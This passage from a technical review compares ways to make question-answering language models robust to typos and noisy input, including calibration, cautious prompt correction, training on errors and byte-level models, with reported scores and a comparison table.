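$$p_T(y) = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

The researchers chose one temperature $T$ for each model, using 840 separate questions without errors. A temperature above 1 makes the model less certain. For example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of two options from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. Changing the temperature can't correct a wrong answer because the order of the options stays the same. It only brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

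Applying a temperature fitted on clean questions shrank Gemma 3 27B's average gap between confidence and accuracy on misspelt questions from 16.6 points to 3.1. Before this correction, the gap was already 16.4 points on clean questions, so typos had added little to it. The same temperature worked on misspelt questions because the model was overconfident about both kinds to nearly the same degree.

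Better confidence estimates could still help a system decide when to check with the user. Depending on the model, 63% to 94% of the correct answers lost at the higher error rate came from the quarter of questions where its two best options had been closest. A system that asked "Did you mean...?" only when the top two options were close would probably catch many of these errors without troubling users much. However, the researchers measured closeness on the clean questions, and a real system would have only the misspelt ones.

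### Making as few edits as possible

Another approach uses a language model as the corrector and limits what it may change. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for small models that run on phones and other devices. A program without a neural network scores each prompt for typos, missing detail and awkward wording. If the prompt looks good, it goes to the model unchanged. Otherwise, one or more helper models fix errors, rephrase the text or add up to three relevant facts.

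The system then compares the edited prompt with the original and rejects the edit if too much has changed. It also checks that the edit keeps numbers, quotations, web addresses and names. However, it recognises a name only as two capitalised words in a row, so it protects "Fort Caroline" but not "Vienna". A separate model rejects corrections that add information or drop a condition.

These precautions make the system very cautious about correcting typos. Each misspelling it recognises adds 0.04 to a prompt's typo score, and other signs, such as a missing question mark, add at most 0.18 in total. The helper that fixes errors runs only when the score is above 0.30. A question therefore needs at least four recognised misspellings before the system tries to correct it. With fewer, it would reach the model as the user typed it.

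Shim and colleagues say the system is meant for typos, but they tested it on prompts with words deleted or replaced. With 15% of the words deleted, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 40.2% accuracy over three tests without the system and 47.6% with it. On clean prompts, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0%, mostly because of the rephrasing and the added facts. The helper that fixes errors added only 0.2 points on clean prompts when used alone, but it accounted for most of the gain on damaged prompts. The system took about one second per question.

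The results support making few edits. Three other methods, which search for longer and more elaborate instructions, lowered the same model's accuracy on clean prompts by 3.9 to 14.9 points. The results do not show how the system handles misspelt words, where the main risk is a wrong correction.

### Training on questions with errors

Developers can also train the model on questions with errors instead of correcting each question. Ravichander and colleagues used their programs to add errors to about 90,000 SQuAD training questions, then trained BERT on the clean and altered questions together. They did this separately for keyboard, speech recognition and translation errors, and once for all three together. The table shows F1 on the natural versions of the test questions, which people had retyped, spoken or translated.

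| BERT's extra training questions | Clean | Retyped | Spoken | Translated from German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.66 | 81.84 | 67.13 | 79.98 |
| Keyboard errors | 83.89 | 82.22 | 66.04 | 80.20 |
| Speech errors | 83.41 | 82.43 | 75.89 | 80.32 |
| Translation errors | 83.17 | 81.05 | 68.11 | 80.83 |
| All three | 80.64 | 78.55 | 74.61 | 80.25 |

Training on speech errors gave the only large gain, raising the score on spoken questions by nearly 9 points and lowering it on clean ones by 1.25. Training on keyboard errors raised the score on retyped questions by 0.4 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.8. The spelling checker helped more with typing errors, adding 1.41 points without any retraining.

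Training on keyboard errors helped much more when the test errors were of the same kind. On questions that the program had corrupted, it raised F1 from 74.4 (the paper also gives this score as 73.6) to 78.8. This recovered over 40% of the loss, compared with about 13% for people's own typos. The model seems to have learned to handle the program's errors more than typing errors in general.

Training on one kind of error therefore only sometimes helps with another. Training on speech errors helped slightly more with retyped questions than training on keyboard errors, but a difference of 0.2 points on 1,190 questions means little. Training on keyboard errors lowered scores on spoken questions, and training on translation errors lowered scores on retyped ones. Training on all the error types at once produced the lowest scores on clean and retyped questions, perhaps because about three quarters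 of the training questions then contained errors.

Retraining BERT on speech errors helped because transcripts usually lack punctuation, so the retrained model had seen many questions without a question mark. When Ravichander and colleagues removed only the question mark from clean questions, the retrained model scored 82.9 and the original scored 79.6. When they removed every function word, the scores were 76.1 and 67.8.

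Its F1 on questions with every noun and adjective removed also rose, from 66.0 to 68.6, but this improvement is less welcome. Such a question often no longer specifies what it is asking, and a careful reader would not try to answer it. Training on errors rewards the model for giving the original answer to a damaged question, and it can't teach the model to recognize when a question is too damaged to answer. Similarly, removing random words from DrQA's training questions made the model more likely to keep its answer after a serious change of meaning.

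### Which errors are easiest to learn

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, compared character errors, replaced words and paraphrased sentences. Character errors did the most harm, and training compensated for them most easily. These errors were not typos, however. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the program replaced a quarter of the characters with others that look the same on screen, such as a Cyrillic letter for a Latin one. It changed the passage and left the question unchanged.

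A person can't see such a change, but it gives the model a different word. A given letter always becomes one of a few look-alikes, so a model can learn the replacements. Typos are much less regular, and a model will have seen few of a word's possible typos in training, so the finding is probably too optimistic for ordinary misspellings.

Wu and colleagues found that, for characters, altering half of the training examples gave about the same improvement as altering all of them. They also combined the answers of three models, trained on clean, half-altered and fully altered text, by keeping each word that appeared in at least two of the answers. When the models answered "Orientalism", "behaviourism identities" and "The discourse of Orientalism", the combined answer was "Orientalism". Combining answers reduced errors on TriviaQA, a harder set of questions, but not on SQuAD.

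Training protects a model much less against typos an attacker has searched for, because the attacker can try every typo of every word and training can't cover them all. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single swap of two letters, chosen to do the most harm, lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 64.1%. Training on such swaps raised it only to 69.2%, whereas the word recogniser raised it to 88.3%. For added letters, accuracy was 50.0% with training and 78.0% with the recogniser.

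### Reading characters or bytes

Instead of repairing broken tokens, a model can read bytes, the units in which computers store text, as ByT5 does (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021). An English letter is one byte, so "provinces" becomes nine units and "provnces" becomes the same sequence with one missing. A typo cannot produce an unfamiliar piece such as "##pird", because there are only 256 possible bytes and the model has seen all the common ones many times. The model has to learn which byte sequences form words, and it can in principle also learn that two nearly identical sequences mean the same thing.

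Xue and colleagues kept the design of ByT5, which reads bytes, close to that of mT5, which reads subword tokens, so that they could compare the two. They report that the byte models are significantly more robust to noise. ByT5 also did better at answering questions about tweets, which contain a lot of informal spelling. The smallest ByT5 scored 65.7 against 54.4 for the smallest mT5, and the largest scored 72.0 against 70.8. But ByT5 also beat mT5 on DROP, whose passages are well edited, with exact-match scores of 65.1 against 38.4 for the smallest models and 78.5 against 69.6 for the largest. The gain on tweets therefore need not come from better handling of misspelt words. Part of it probably comes from how the models use their parameters. In the smallest mT5, 85% of the parameters belong to the tables for its large vocabulary, while ByT5 uses nearly all of its parameters in its layers.

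The main drawback of reading bytes is that the same text is about 4.1 times as long in bytes as in mT5's tokens. The work of an attention step grows with the square of the length, so it would be roughly 17 times as much for the same passage. When Xue and colleagues trained the models for equal numbers of steps, ByT5 also saw about a quarter as much text. On general language tests, the larger versions of ByT5 scored slightly below mT5. According to Xue and colleagues, CANINE, another model from 2021, which reads characters, beat the multilingual version of BERT, but that comparison was across languages and did not test misspelling.

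These costs have kept byte models from replacing subword models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) says that byte models consistently lag in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks, and that the leading language models still rely almost exclusively on subword tokens. Most chatbot users therefore can't choose a byte model, and the evidence for this remedy comes mostly from smaller research models.

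The model in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps GPT-2's tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spelling get similar vectors. If one letter is wrong, most pairs of byte and position stay the same. In a test with 110 pairs of prompts, one with a typo and one without, a 124-million-parameter model of this kind predicted the same next token for both prompts more often than a model with ordinary vectors. It still failed when the typo was severe and the model did not know the fact. A missing letter may be harder for it than a wrong one, since every later letter in the token moves to a new position.

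Ravichander and colleagues conclude that character-level input does not guarantee robustness to typos on its own. Despite its letter vectors, BiDAF lost 14.2 points of F1 on NoiseQA's program-made typos, more than BERT or RoBERTa. A version of BiDAF with ELMo, whose vectors are also built from characters, lost 11.6. BiDAF is an imperfect test, because a typo still turns its word vector into the one for unknown words. But Pruthi and colleagues found that a model that read film reviews only by letter was more vulnerable to typos found by adversarial search than a model that looked up whole words. A whole-word model receives the same "unknown word" for almost any typo, whereas a letter model receives a different input for each one, which gives an attacker more to try.

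### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in what a developer needs and in which errors they leave behind.

| Remedy | What it needs | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repair from the passage | The right passage in advance | Correct words that resemble a passage word |
| Spelling checker | A dictionary that includes the names | Rare names, and typos that form real words |
| Codes for words | Retraining, and about 10 points of accuracy on clean text | Words that share a code |
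| Training on errors | Access to the model, and examples of the errors users make | Kinds of error missing from the training |
| Reading bytes | A new model, and more computation | Words whose correct form the model cannot infer |

On this evidence, a cautious spelling checker is the most practical choice for ordinary users' typing errors. It works with any model, including one the developer can't retrain, and it recovered more of the lost performance on the retyped questions than training on errors did. For spoken questions, the first step is to add the question mark, and training on transcripts is worth the small effort.

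None of these remedies makes a model use the whole question. A checker leaves "Which river avoids Vienna?" unchanged because it contains no error, and a model that picks a sentence because it contains "Vienna" still answers "the Danube". A byte model receives every letter of "avoids" but can ignore the word as easily as a model that reads tokens.

Other training addresses this fault directly. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to decline questions with a changed name or word, and Feng and colleagues trained DrQA to give low-confidence answers to shortened ones. Neither method was designed for typos. A model that learns to decline "Which river flows through Venice?" when the passage mentions only Vienna might also decline a question that misspells Vienna as "Vienma". A developer who combines either method with training on typos would have to test that answers stay the same when a question is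 misspelt and change when its meaning changes.
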